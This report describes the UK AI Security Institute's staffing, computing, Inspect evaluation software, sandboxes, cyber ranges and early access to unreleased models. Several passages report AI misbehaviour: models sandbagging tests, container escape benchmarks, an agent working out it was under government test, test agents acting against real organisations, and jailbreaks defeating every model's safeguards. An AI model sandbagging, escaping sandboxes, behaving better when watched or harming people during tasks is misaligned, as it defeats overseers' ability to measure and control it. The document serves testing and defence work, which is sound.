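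Secondments work in a similar way. A secondee works for the government for a fixed period while remaining an employee of another organisation, which may keep paying the salary. The Taskforce's first secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, came to help design evaluations of social effects. They are the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern new technology. The Institute's adverts still mention secondment as a way to join, and the British government agreed on exchanges with Canada's institute in 2024 and with Australia's in May 2026 (ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* covers the Australian agreement).

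The San Francisco office seems to have mattered less. The Institute announced it in May 2024, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the office would open that summer and first hire technical staff and a research director. This would have let the Institute recruit people who didn't want to leave California. But the careers page of late 2026 offers a choice between London and six other British cities, and doesn't mention San Francisco. The Institute may still have people there, but it evidently doesn't recruit for the office as it had planned.

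According to The Star, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, chose the Institute in London over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, and by May 2026 he was leading a red team at the Institute. A company could have paid him more, but it would have been less likely to put him in charge of attacking every leading developer's safeguards at that age. The Institute explicitly promises early responsibility on its careers page, and the government can offer this at no cost.

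### The civil servants around the researchers

The Taskforce needed civil servants to sign contracts for cloud computing, sponsor visas and decide who could see classified documents, which newly hired researchers couldn't do. Its first progress report described building the civil service team as just as important as building the technical one. Before he moved to Downing Street, the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had headed the Cabinet Office staff who planned the response to COVID during the pandemic's first year, and had managed officials working on Brexit talks and laws. This work didn't involve AI, but he had learned from it how to get urgent decisions from several departments at once. The Prime Minister had released him for the job, which showed the rest of Whitehall how important the Taskforce was.

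In his May 2024 report, Hogarth left readers “to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome”, but the hiring rules give some idea of them. The Institute has to follow the Civil Service Commission's recruitment rules, under which it lists all its selection criteria in the job advert. Within these rules, it has built a hiring process similar to a technology company's. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test at home, and have two to four interviews, the last with senior leaders. Even for non-technical jobs, the Institute doesn't ask for the formulaic answers (situation, task, action, result) that civil service interviews are known for.

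Nationality matters much less for technical staff than it does elsewhere in government. The Institute can hire researchers and engineers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Without this exception it could not have employed Davies or many others, since so much of the world's experience with frontier models is in California. (American federal hiring rules differ, and affect how quickly a US testbed could find staff.)

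Security vetting is a harder problem. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and the Institute strongly prefers people who are also eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level above it usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. An American researcher who moves to London can therefore start work but may have to wait two years to read certain classified material. According to Wallich, the vetting process can prevent experts from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. The best argument for a state tester is that it has access to secrets, but this argument is weaker if the people who understand the models best have to wait longest for that access, as they may.

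The Institute can get around this by having a cleared weapons specialist write the questions and judge the answers while an uncleared engineer builds the software that puts the questions to the model. But each then has to work without knowing everything the other knows.

### Partners who supplied skills early

The Taskforce had to show results at the Bletchley Park summit, only about 18 weeks after it began, and it could not hire enough people in that time. It therefore relied on outside organisations. In September 2023 it announced four partners, each of which had skills that it lacked:

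- ARC Evals contributed its experience of testing models for autonomy.
- Trail of Bits put Heidy Khlaaf in charge of the work on cybersecurity. She had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex.
- The Collective Intelligence Project sent the two secondees who worked on social evaluations.
- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, connected the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit.

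By 30 October there were 11 partners. They now included Gryphon Scientific, which specialised in biosecurity, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use them. OpenMined was to build software that would let governments and research organisations work together on AI safety. Three months later the Institute had over 20 partner organisations, about as many as it had technical researchers. They included the software company Fuzzy Labs and FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research.

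The partnerships gave the Taskforce access to specialists within weeks, and it could stop paying for skills it no longer needed. Some work could also go ahead while its own recruits served notice periods or waited for visas. A government starting from nothing would probably have to use similar partnerships.

But the number of partners is an even weaker measure than years of experience. The reports don't give the size of any contract, and a partnership could mean anything from a dedicated team to a few meetings. Partners also keep much of what they learn. If a contractor writes the Institute's biology questions, the Institute needs its own biologists to judge them and to replace them when they become too easy for the models. According to Ilott and Leung, by November 2024 the Institute had built enough expertise, tools and infrastructure of its own to run several testing exercises at once.

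### Who has left

The Institute publishes no turnover rate, so the best evidence of turnover is its leaders' careers. Its *Fourth progress report* named four research leaders in May 2024: Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Leung. By late 2026 only Summerfield was still a research director. The careers page describes Irving as the former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director, though it still uses their praise of the Institute to attract applicants. According to the Cabinet Office, Leung stepped back from her full-time roles as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

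The AI Security Institute has also had at least three directors in little more than three years. Ilott was still director in November 2024, and Adam Beaumont held the post by December 2025, when he wrote the institute's review of that year. Henry de Zoete, a technology investor who had advised an earlier Prime Minister on AI, had taken over by late 2026. Ilott stayed in government and will lead the new AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

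This is a lot of turnover among the Institute's leaders, but it is less alarming than it looks, because academics who join part-time often mean to go back, and two or three years is a normal stay for a senior technical person in this industry. The Institute has also found similar replacements. Pawan Mudigonda, its other research director, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that discovers and improves algorithms. Hogarth is still chair, and Nate Burnikell, who has been at the Institute since it began, now leads it with de Zoete.

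Losses outside the research teams can be as serious. Antony Declercq was the Institute's head of institutional strategy and led the government's work on designing institutions for AI security regulation. According to RAND's *Antony Declercq*, he now works on AI policy at RAND Europe, part of a research organisation that has partnered with the Institute, so the Institute may still benefit from his knowledge. The loss of social expertise when Chowdhury left in early 2024 was perhaps more lasting. In the techUK article *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, Buckley (2024) called her departure a notable loss. Summerfield took over the societal work, but the Institute's research areas have since moved away from bias and discrimination, on which Chowdhury was an expert.

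Nobody outside the Institute can tell how long its ordinary researchers and engineers stay, which matters more for testing than who leads the Institute. If a quarter of a technical staff of 100 left every year, the Institute would have to hire 25 people a year to stay the same size, equal to about two-thirds of its average annual net growth so far.

### Testers who come from the companies they test

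The Institute recruits from a few companies because that is where people learn to work with frontier models. Its red team works with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and it tests those companies' safeguards. Some of the staff will presumably return to industry, where salaries are higher. Staff may therefore test a former or future employer too gently, or word a finding too kindly.

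Past employment can create a financial interest too. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, and somebody who left OpenAI with shares in it could lose money if a bad test result delayed a release. A tester who has spent two years finding weaknesses in several developers' unreleased models also has confidential information that each developer's rivals would like to have. Both problems can arise even when everyone is honest, since people's interests can influence them without their noticing.

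The Taskforce relied on DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy and, for people who left, the civil service's business appointment rules. These rules allow the government to delay an official's move to an outside employer or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues. Because the rules are mostly terms of employment, they are difficult to enforce against someone who has already left.

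The rules were also written for other officials, typically those who award contracts or make policy that affects a company, and they fit testers less well. The first progress report doesn't mention shareholdings, or whether someone who has just left a company may test its models. Requiring staff to sell such shares, or keeping them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, would be sensible. But with 23 researchers, as in early 2024, applying such rules strictly could have left the Institute without anyone qualified to lead some of the tests. Fewer people will also join if a long waiting period after they leave the Institute makes it hard to return to industry.

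Partners and advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, for example, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, had run a team at OpenAI. He had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, which was one of the Taskforce's first four partners. The Taskforce published both links in its first report. In a field this small, it would have been difficult to assemble a board of experts without such links.

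The bias may be small in practice. Red-teamers build their reputations by finding flaws, and a company hiring security researchers will be more impressed by a serious jailbreak than by a favourable report. According to Satariano and Mozur, the Institute's staff had found serious weaknesses in every leading model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This suggests that former employees are not protecting their old companies in any obvious way, though a tester could still be lenient by reporting one weakness and not looking for others.

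The bigger danger is probably in judgements that leave no record, such as how many days to spend on a model or whether to warn ministers about a borderline result. A second team can check some of these by repeating the test independently. The Institute got this kind of check from several joint exercises with the US government in its first year, although the American testers come from the same few companies and universities as the Institute's.

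## Computers, software and secure test environments

When the Institute tests a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, the model usually runs on the developer's own computers. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The testers send text over the internet and get text back, and the developer charges by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. A laptop is enough to send a question set and collect the answers. A set of 200 questions, at 1,500 tokens per question and answer, uses 300,000 tokens and would cost £1.20 at an illustrative price of £4 per million. A developer can also provide access for free.

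An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which the Institute tested in 2026. Testers can pay a hosting company to run it, but that company can see their questions. To run it privately, they need specialised processors with a lot of fast memory. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If each processor has roughly 100 gigabytes, they need at least ten to hold the model, and perhaps 16 to leave room for the text being processed.

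Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can take much more memory than running it. The standard method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, because it also tracks how each one is changing. For the same model, that is 16,000 gigabytes, or 160 processors. Some methods train only a small add-on and need little more memory than running the model. Testers fine-tune models partly to find out whether someone could train the safeguards away. The Institute studied this in October 2026 for open-weight models of proteins whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning could undo its effect.

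Researchers who study a model's internals also need its weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments for them. The researchers record the numbers that pass through the model while it works and look for patterns, such as signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

The Institute needs a supercomputer mainly for research on open-weight models and for experiments that change or look inside a model. Most tests of closed models don't need one.

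### From borrowed computers to Isambard-AI

In the summer of 2023, Downing Street's data science team arranged enough computing for the Taskforce to start fine-tuning models and studying how they work inside, which is known as interpretability research. But Computer Weekly reported that autumn that the Taskforce also saw a need for computing to run large interpretability experiments.

The Institute now does much of its daily work in a commercial cloud. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes a research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) that gives researchers a virtual machine, data storage and computing power. In the job advert *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, the Institute asks for experience with AWS; Kubernetes, which starts and stops large numbers of small isolated programs; and Slurm, which manages the queue of jobs on a supercomputer.

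Public contracts reveal very little about the Institute's spending on cloud computing. A December 2023 contract notice naming the Institute records £30,000 for 25 days of "research evaluation and compute capacity" from Advai, a London company, under the government's framework for buying cloud hosting. That would hardly pay for a year's work by a sizeable team. Any larger bills may be in contracts that don't mention the Institute. DSIT's shared services unit, for instance, signed an £18.1 million contract with AWS that runs from June 2025 to September 2027, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for contract notices. The notice lists three other digital teams as the reason for the purchase, so the contract can't be counted as the Institute's spending, but it shows how a department buys cloud services in bulk.

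The Taskforce also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer where it planned to do research that needed more computing power. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) lists this among the Taskforce's achievements of autumn 2023. The completed machine has 5,448 Nvidia processors and launched in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

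A traditional supercomputer often takes three to five years to go from funding to use. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that this one took under 18 months to build. The university brought suppliers into the design early, ran parts of the project in parallel and put the machine in a modular data centre assembled from prefabricated units. The engineers had hoped to have the full system in production by the end of 2024 but missed that date by about half a year.

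According to the draft programme of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, the Institute had used the machine since the earliest pilots, before the launch, for everything from daily coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. In one resulting project listed in the programme, a red team and a blue team played a game to test ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. The more effective methods needed deeper access to the model than outside testers often have.

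### What £1.5 billion of computing means

The Institute's website advertises priority access to more than "£1.5 billion of compute". This is the value of a national programme, not money that the Institute can spend. The programme consists of the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, and a separate project for an even larger supercomputer. In May 2024 the Institute described the same £1.5 billion as an investment in computing for government and academia. The full Isambard-AI was then still more than a year from its launch, so the figure included machines that nobody could use yet.

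The sum is about 23 times the Institute's £66 million budget. Isambard-AI alone would have been too expensive for it. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) puts the total investment in the machine at over £300 million over five years, including over £200 million for the hardware, data centre and cooling. That is at least £60 million a year, which is all the money the Institute gets annually under its four-year settlement.

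Sharing the machine makes it affordable. If all 5,448 processors ran continuously for five years, £300 million would work out at about £1.26 per processor-hour. The true cost is higher, because no supercomputer is always full and £300 million is a minimum. At £1.26 per processor-hour, running the trillion-parameter model on 16 processors for a month would cost about £15,000, and a week of fine-tuning on 160 would cost about £34,000. Using 1 per cent of the machine for a year would cost £600,000, roughly the Institute's annual spending per technical employee.

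The Institute's website doesn't specify how many hours its "priority access" to Isambard-AI includes, or what happens when its jobs compete with those of universities, companies and start-ups, all of which can apply to use the machine. Queues are a nuisance for research, but a more serious problem in the last days before a model's release. Commercial cloud capacity can help at such times because customers can rent it at short notice, usually at a higher price. The government has also considered adding cloud capacity to the national programme. BWL Group's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* describes a tender for a fixed amount of cloud computing, with more on demand, which users would reach through the same website as the public supercomputers.

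### How Inspect runs a test

The Institute wrote its own evaluation software, called Inspect. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, normally with the right answers. A procedure called the solver gives each task to the model and lets it work, and a scorer marks the result. If the model can use tools, the test usually also has a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the software carries out the model's commands.

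Suppose that the Institute wants to know whether a model can find a password that a careless administrator has left on a server. The author of the test writes one entry in the dataset, with the instruction "find the password of the backup account" and the correct answer, "heron-42". The author also prepares a small imitation server and hides the password in an old script. The solver gives the model a command line and an allowance of 30 commands. The test then runs like this:

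1. Inspect starts a fresh copy of the server in the sandbox.
2. The solver sends the model the instruction and a description of the command line.
3. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists all the files in a folder.
4. Inspect runs the command inside the sandbox and sends the output back to the model.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model gives an answer or runs out of commands.
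6. The scorer checks whether the answer contains "heron-42", and Inspect saves a complete log and deletes the server.

One run is weak evidence, because the same model can take a different route each time. If it succeeds in seven of ten runs, the success rate is 70 per cent with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The testers would need 84 runs to reduce the error to five points. Because each part of the test is separate, they can change only the model, which makes a comparison between two companies' models fair. They can also keep the model and try a better solver, to see whether the first result underestimated the model's ability.

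The scorer is simple here because the answer is a fixed piece of text. If the task were to plan an experiment, a human expert or a second model would have to mark it. Models can be poor examiners, and the Institute has published a statistical method for checking them. A scorer that only checks for fixed text doesn't show how the model got its answer. The model may have guessed the password or found it through a mistake in the test, so researchers read the logs. These can be far too long to read in full, and the Institute's engineers have released Transect, a program that helps researchers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to check.

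### Why the Institute gave its software away

The Institute released Inspect as open source in May 2024, so that anyone could use and change it for free. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*, Hogarth said the reason was that testers can only work together if they share a way of running evaluations. He also wanted to give something back to open-source AI projects, whose work had inspired the team. The Institute probably had a practical motive too, since outsiders can find bugs and add features at no cost to it, and recruits may already know the software.

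The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, seems to have succeeded. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. METR, formerly ARC Evals, built its own cloud platform for evaluations on top of Inspect. Apollo Research gave up its in-house software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. DSIT's annual report calls Inspect an "international reference point", but a specialist company's decision to replace its own software is better evidence of quality.

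Because Inspect is widely used, a bug in it could distort the results of several organisations at once, and they might take the agreement between their results as confirmation. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. The Institute can avoid this for its most sensitive tests by keeping them private while still sharing the software.

The Institute went further in June 2026 and published a guide to the rest of its system. AISI's Engineering Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers:

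- Evaluate, which is Inspect itself
- Isolate, which covers sandboxes
- Connect, a layer between researchers and the companies' models, which records the queries and controls their cost
- Run, the platform on which researchers work
- Scale, the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models

The Institute spent two years building this system, and suggests that other organisations use the guide as a plan for “building their own AISI”. A new testing body could therefore skip much of the early engineering, but would still need engineers to run the system. The Institute has several teams for this. According to its job advert *Software Engineer*, their work includes Inspect, systems that run many evaluations at once, and a platform where colleagues can use open-weight models for tests and for studies with human volunteers.

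### Keeping the model's commands in the sandbox

The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox. The model runs on a developer's server or on the Institute's processors, and Inspect sends into the sandbox only the commands that the model has asked for, so every action passes through software that the testers control. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) notes that a future model might exploit this arrangement by putting something in a command's output that tricks or attacks Inspect's own code.

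The toolkit separates three kinds of isolation. Limits on tools determine whether the model can run code. Host isolation stops a program in the sandbox from taking over the host computer. Network isolation determines which other systems that program can reach, including the internet. A test can be strict in one respect and loose in another, so a senior official and the technical lead choose the combination for each evaluation.

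For host isolation, the Institute offers software based on three existing products:

| Product | What it provides | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | a few containers on one computer | getting started and simple tasks |
| Kubernetes | many containers, which start and stop on demand | complex environments and large numbers of runs |
| Proxmox | complete virtual machines | high-risk evaluations |

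A container uses little memory and starts in seconds, but it shares the core of its host's operating system, and a flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder but uses more memory and takes longer to start. In March 2026 the Institute published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests of whether models can break out of containers. Its engineers can use the results to decide when a model needs stronger isolation than a container provides.

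A sandbox can also leak information even if the agent inside does not escape. In April 2026 the Institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent worked out the Institute's name and the identity of a human operator, and put together a timeline of some of the Institute's research. Such leaks reduce secrecy and could also distort test results, because a model that recognises a government test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

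Strong host isolation does not stop agents from causing harm through a network connection that testers leave open. In July 2026, agents in one of the Institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations over an internet connection that the testers had deliberately allowed. The Institute stressed, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, that the agents had not escaped from their sandbox. The sandbox worked as intended, but the test permitted the agents to do too much. On 1 October the Institute published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations since the incident and the work that remained.

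### How to build a cyber range

The password test uses one imitation server. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, the Institute needs an imitation network, called a cyber range. Its builders start with a story, such as an intruder who wants a company's customer records, and work out a chain of steps that leads to them. They set up a virtual machine for each computer in the story, install ordinary software on it and plant the weaknesses that the chain requires, such as an out-of-date program or a reused password. Then they divide the network so that the intruder has to take over one machine to get to the next.

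The builders also need a way to measure how far a model gets through the range. They can hide a secret text at each stage, so that a model that completes six of ten stages scores higher than one that fails at the first. A human expert should attack the range before any model does, to confirm that the full chain of stages can be completed and to provide a time for comparison. After each attempt, the software has to restore every machine to its original state, or the next model may benefit from changes the last one made. Running ten attempts at once requires ten copies of the network.

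By March 2026 the Institute had tested seven models on two cyber ranges it had commissioned for extended attacks. It has also released Inspect Cyber, a package that makes it easier to write such tests for Inspect.

A range is still simpler than a real company's network. Its builders know that a way in exists, which an attacker normally doesn't, and nobody detects and blocks the intruder unless the builders add defenders. A model's success on a range shows that it can carry out a long attack on a weak network, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a network that security staff monitor.

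The Institute tried a more realistic target in 2026, when it spent two weeks attacking its own research platform. The engineers used a separate copy that had the same defences as the real one but contained no real data. They assumed that an attacker already had a researcher's ordinary access and wanted to reach other people's files. They pointed several models at the platform in three different ways:

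- A commercial coding agent read the source code and listed possible weaknesses. This was the easiest method to set up and produced the most warnings, but many turned out to be harmless, and experienced engineers needed so much time to sort them that it became the most laborious method of all.
- An agent in Inspect attacked the platform on its own.
- A security researcher worked with a coding agent and approved each action before it ran.

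The second and third methods both found a flaw that let an ordinary user access other users' data. The attack needed five separate steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. They have since fixed it.

### Why long tasks cost more

A model can answer a question in one reply, but an attack on a range may take hundreds. The cost also rises faster than the number of steps, because the model has no memory between replies and the software has to send it the whole history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. After *n* steps it has processed a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The table shows the cost at £4 per million tokens, excluding the model's output.

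| Test | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions at 1,500 tokens each | 0.3 million | £1.20 |
| one attempt of 100 steps | 5.05 million | about £20 |
| one attempt of 500 steps | 125 million | about £500 |

Five times as many steps cost 25 times as much. In practice the difference is smaller, because developers charge less for text the model has just read, and the software can shorten the record of earlier steps. With a 90 per cent discount on repeated text, the 500-step attempt would cost about £52. But testers need many attempts at each task, with several models and sometimes several solvers, so the total soon reaches thousands of pounds.

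The few costs the Institute has published are of a similar size. In the exercise on its own platform, one model used under £150 in tokens to find the five-step attack, and the whole project used less than £1,000. If five people worked on it full-time for the two weeks, and each cost £150,000 a year, their time cost about £29,000, far more than the tokens.

Saving money on tokens can also make a result misleading. Evaluators usually limit the computing a model may use in each attempt. In early 2026 the Institute and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models solved more cyber tasks when they had larger budgets. That summer the Institute added that raising the limit also changes how fast the whole field appears to be advancing. Evaluators who set a low limit are therefore implicitly assuming that an attacker would spend little, but a state or a criminal gang could easily afford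 £500.

Testers still have to decide when to stop repeating a test, and the Institute's optstop tool helps them spend money where it is most useful. It repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. If a model has solved a task in 20 runs out of 20, for example, another 20 runs will add little information.

Designing the tests costs far more than running them. By November 2024 the Institute had put thousands of staff hours into its evaluation suites and had bought more work from outside. Contracts Finder (2024) lists £293,151 for less than three months of cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts, gives £235,084 for biology evaluations in which the model has tools, with the work done in the United States. A later contract there, for research and evaluations, is worth £5 million. The money mainly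 buys expertise, some of which the Institute has to buy again when models become good enough to pass the tests.

### Protecting unreleased models and their test results

If an unreleased model stays on its developer's servers, the Institute can't lose the weights, but it still holds the access keys and the logs of what the model did. It may also have a list of ways around the safeguards, which would be valuable to a criminal or a rival company. This makes the five-step attack on the research platform worrying. The engineers found it in the copy, but the real platform had the same flaw, so one compromised account could have exposed other researchers' work.

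A basic commercial alarm system missed everything the agents did. A more advanced system detected some of their aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials.

The Institute also hires security companies to look for weaknesses by trying to break into its applications. A £150,000 contract listed on Find a Tender covers tests of up to 20 applications a year, to the standard that the government uses for its own systems. Find a Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) records a short-term contract with Avella Security for work inside the Institute. DSIT justified this contract by the need for “immediate continuity of delivery”, which suggests that the Institute relied on contractors for part of its security in the summer of the incident.

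Weights need stronger protection, because whoever steals them can keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards. The Institute is working on this with DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on defending computer systems. DSIT's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists the dangers their joint research programme is meant to address, including the theft of weights, the theft of data that a model is processing, and damage by autonomous agents inside the system. The difficulty is protecting the weights without making the model too slow or unreliable to use. If the programme succeeds, developers might be more willing to let a government hold a copy of an unreleased model, which would make research on its internals much easier.

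Less is known about the Institute's use of other agencies' facilities. It has worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, and helped the Government Cyber Coordination Centre with an exercise similar to the one on its own platform, but neither project shows where the Institute runs tests that involve classified material. An ordinary commercial cloud account would be unsuitable for questions about how to make a nerve agent work, so the Institute presumably uses separate systems for these, either its own or a security agency's. Another government would have to plan for such systems from the beginning, since neither Inspect nor a shared supercomputer can replace them.

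## Getting access to unreleased models in 2023 and 2024

No British law obliges a developer to show the Institute a model before releasing it, so the Institute has tested unreleased closed models only when companies chose to provide them. In 2023 the companies had several likely reasons to agree. Governments were still deciding how to regulate AI, and a developer that helped with testing could hope for lighter rules and a better reputation. The developer also got a free check from people who knew about weapons and hacking, and it didn't have to act on the results.

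### The promises of 2023

In mid-2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised the British government deep access to their models. Sunak announced this in June as "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. His government had only one frontier AI researcher at the time, so it could not have made much use of the access yet.

A wider commitment to safety testing followed on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024) counted nine companies, presumably because Google owns DeepMind. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but isn't on the testing list.

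The participants agreed on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and said that tests should take place both before and after deployment. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone. But the text is a chair's summary of a discussion, with no penalty for a company that changes its mind. It also left most of the practical questions open:

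- Which models count as the next generation? A developer can release a much better model as an update under an old name.
- How many days or weeks do the testers get?
- Do they get the version that customers will use, or one without safeguards?
- What happens if they find something dangerous?

In the statement, governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate models “developed within their countries”. This was awkward for Britain because, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, most of the other companies are American. For models from abroad, governments only kept the responsibility to protect their own citizens and said they would plan to share test results where they safely could. An American official could reasonably conclude that the United States should test American models and tell Britain what it found.

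The Institute later made agreements with individual developers, which can settle such points in private.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an outside tester: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to holding a full copy. The last column of the table shows what is publicly known about the Institute's access to closed models.

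| Access | What testers can do with it | Has the Institute had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | send text and read the replies, as a customer would | yes, since its first tests |
| Queries with safeguards off | see what the model can do when nothing blocks the request | yes by 2026, but no sign of it in 2024 |
| Internal reasoning | read the steps the model writes down before it answers | in part: the model tested in October 2024 wrote some in its normal output |
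| Probabilities and activations | see how likely the model was to answer differently, or record the numbers inside it | no public sign |
| Fine-tuning | train the model further, for example to remove its refusals | no public sign |
| Weights | all of the above, on the testers' own computers | no public sign, except for open-weight models |

Charnock and colleagues call the first three black-box access, because testers see only the model's outputs. Limited access to probabilities or activations is grey-box access. White-box access is full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it.

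Switching off the safeguards matters because when a model refuses a request, such as explaining how to grow a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. They can look for a jailbreak, but this takes days they need for other tests, and if they fail, somebody with more time may find one after the release. A developer can avoid the problem by providing a version that doesn't refuse.

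Seeing a model's probabilities can help testers detect abilities that it shows only rarely. Suppose a model gets a dangerous step right in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 50 attempts this is about 61 per cent, so testers would probably miss the ability. They would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If the step is a short answer and the developer lets testers read the model's probabilities, they can see the 1 per cent directly.

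Time and query limits matter for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues describe access periods ranging from under a week to more than 20 working days. One of their examples of a short period is the Institute's access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which lasted less than a week. Deep access is of little use in so short a time, because testers have to adapt their methods to each model.

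A developer can save testers some of that time by sharing its own test results or explaining how its safeguards work, so that they can go straight to the likely weak points. The testers can also use this information to check the developer's claims, which is hard to do from the model's answers alone.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. A skilled tester can work out details of a model's design, such as its size, from its output probabilities. Testers who work with several developers may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another, and supervising them takes up engineers' time just before a release. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements. They are probably right for most kinds of access, but a developer also has to trust the tester's own security, and the flaw that engineers found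 in the Institute's research platform in 2026 would have made that harder.

### The first tests

The results that follow come from models that are long out of date and are no guide to what AI can do now.

By February 2024 the Institute had begun testing models before release. Hogarth didn't name any model or developer, but he listed areas of testing that largely matched the priorities in the founding paper. The work on misuse at first covered only chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

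He wrote of “models from leading AI companies”, in the plural. In May, however, the AI Security Institute claimed only that it had tested “a frontier model” before deployment, which the Chancellor had mentioned in the Budget that spring. Several tests may have been under way in February and only one finished by May. The Institute published no results, so outsiders can't judge how thorough this first test was.

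The April 2024 exercise was different because the Institute used five models that were already public. It needed nobody's permission to test them and could publish what it found, though it still replaced the models' names with colours. It tested them in four areas:

- In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions written by experts. Several did about as well as people with PhD-level training.
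- In cybersecurity, several solved simple challenges meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with those for university students.
- As agents, two of the five completed short tasks such as simple software problems. None could plan and carry out the longer ones.
- Basic jailbreaks worked on the safeguards of all five, and some models gave harmful answers even when the testers made no special effort.

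These results set a baseline for comparing unreleased models later. The safeguards result was the most worrying, because the biology score showed that the models had knowledge that needed safeguarding. But a question set can't show whether a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work.

Journalists reported that the Bletchley promises had produced little. In February, the Financial Times wrote that companies wanted to know more about the Institute's tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if a test found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the Institute test a model before release. The Institute replied in May that it had seen “real engagement from the leading companies” on pre-deployment testing and would share more in due course.

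The two accounts are compatible, since companies can negotiate at length without handing over a model. One completed test in the six months after Bletchley fits Politico's story better than it fits the summit's promises. The companies' questions were also fair, because the summit had left these points open and a developer planning a launch would want to know whether a test takes four days or four weeks.

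In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the Institute had tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the Institute had probably received only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It added that Google DeepMind had let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off. The argument relies on what Anthropic left out, but it is reasonable, since Anthropic described its methods for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal research techniques.

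### Two joint tests with the Americans

The first unreleased model for which the Institute published detailed results was the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Institute tested it jointly with the US institute before its release on 22 October 2024, and they published their findings four weeks after the release. According to their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran the tests on a small set of practice tasks and read the results, looking for faults that had held the model back. They then corrected the instructions and test environments, ran the full set, and reviewed the results again. The report calls the period of access “limited” without giving a number of days.

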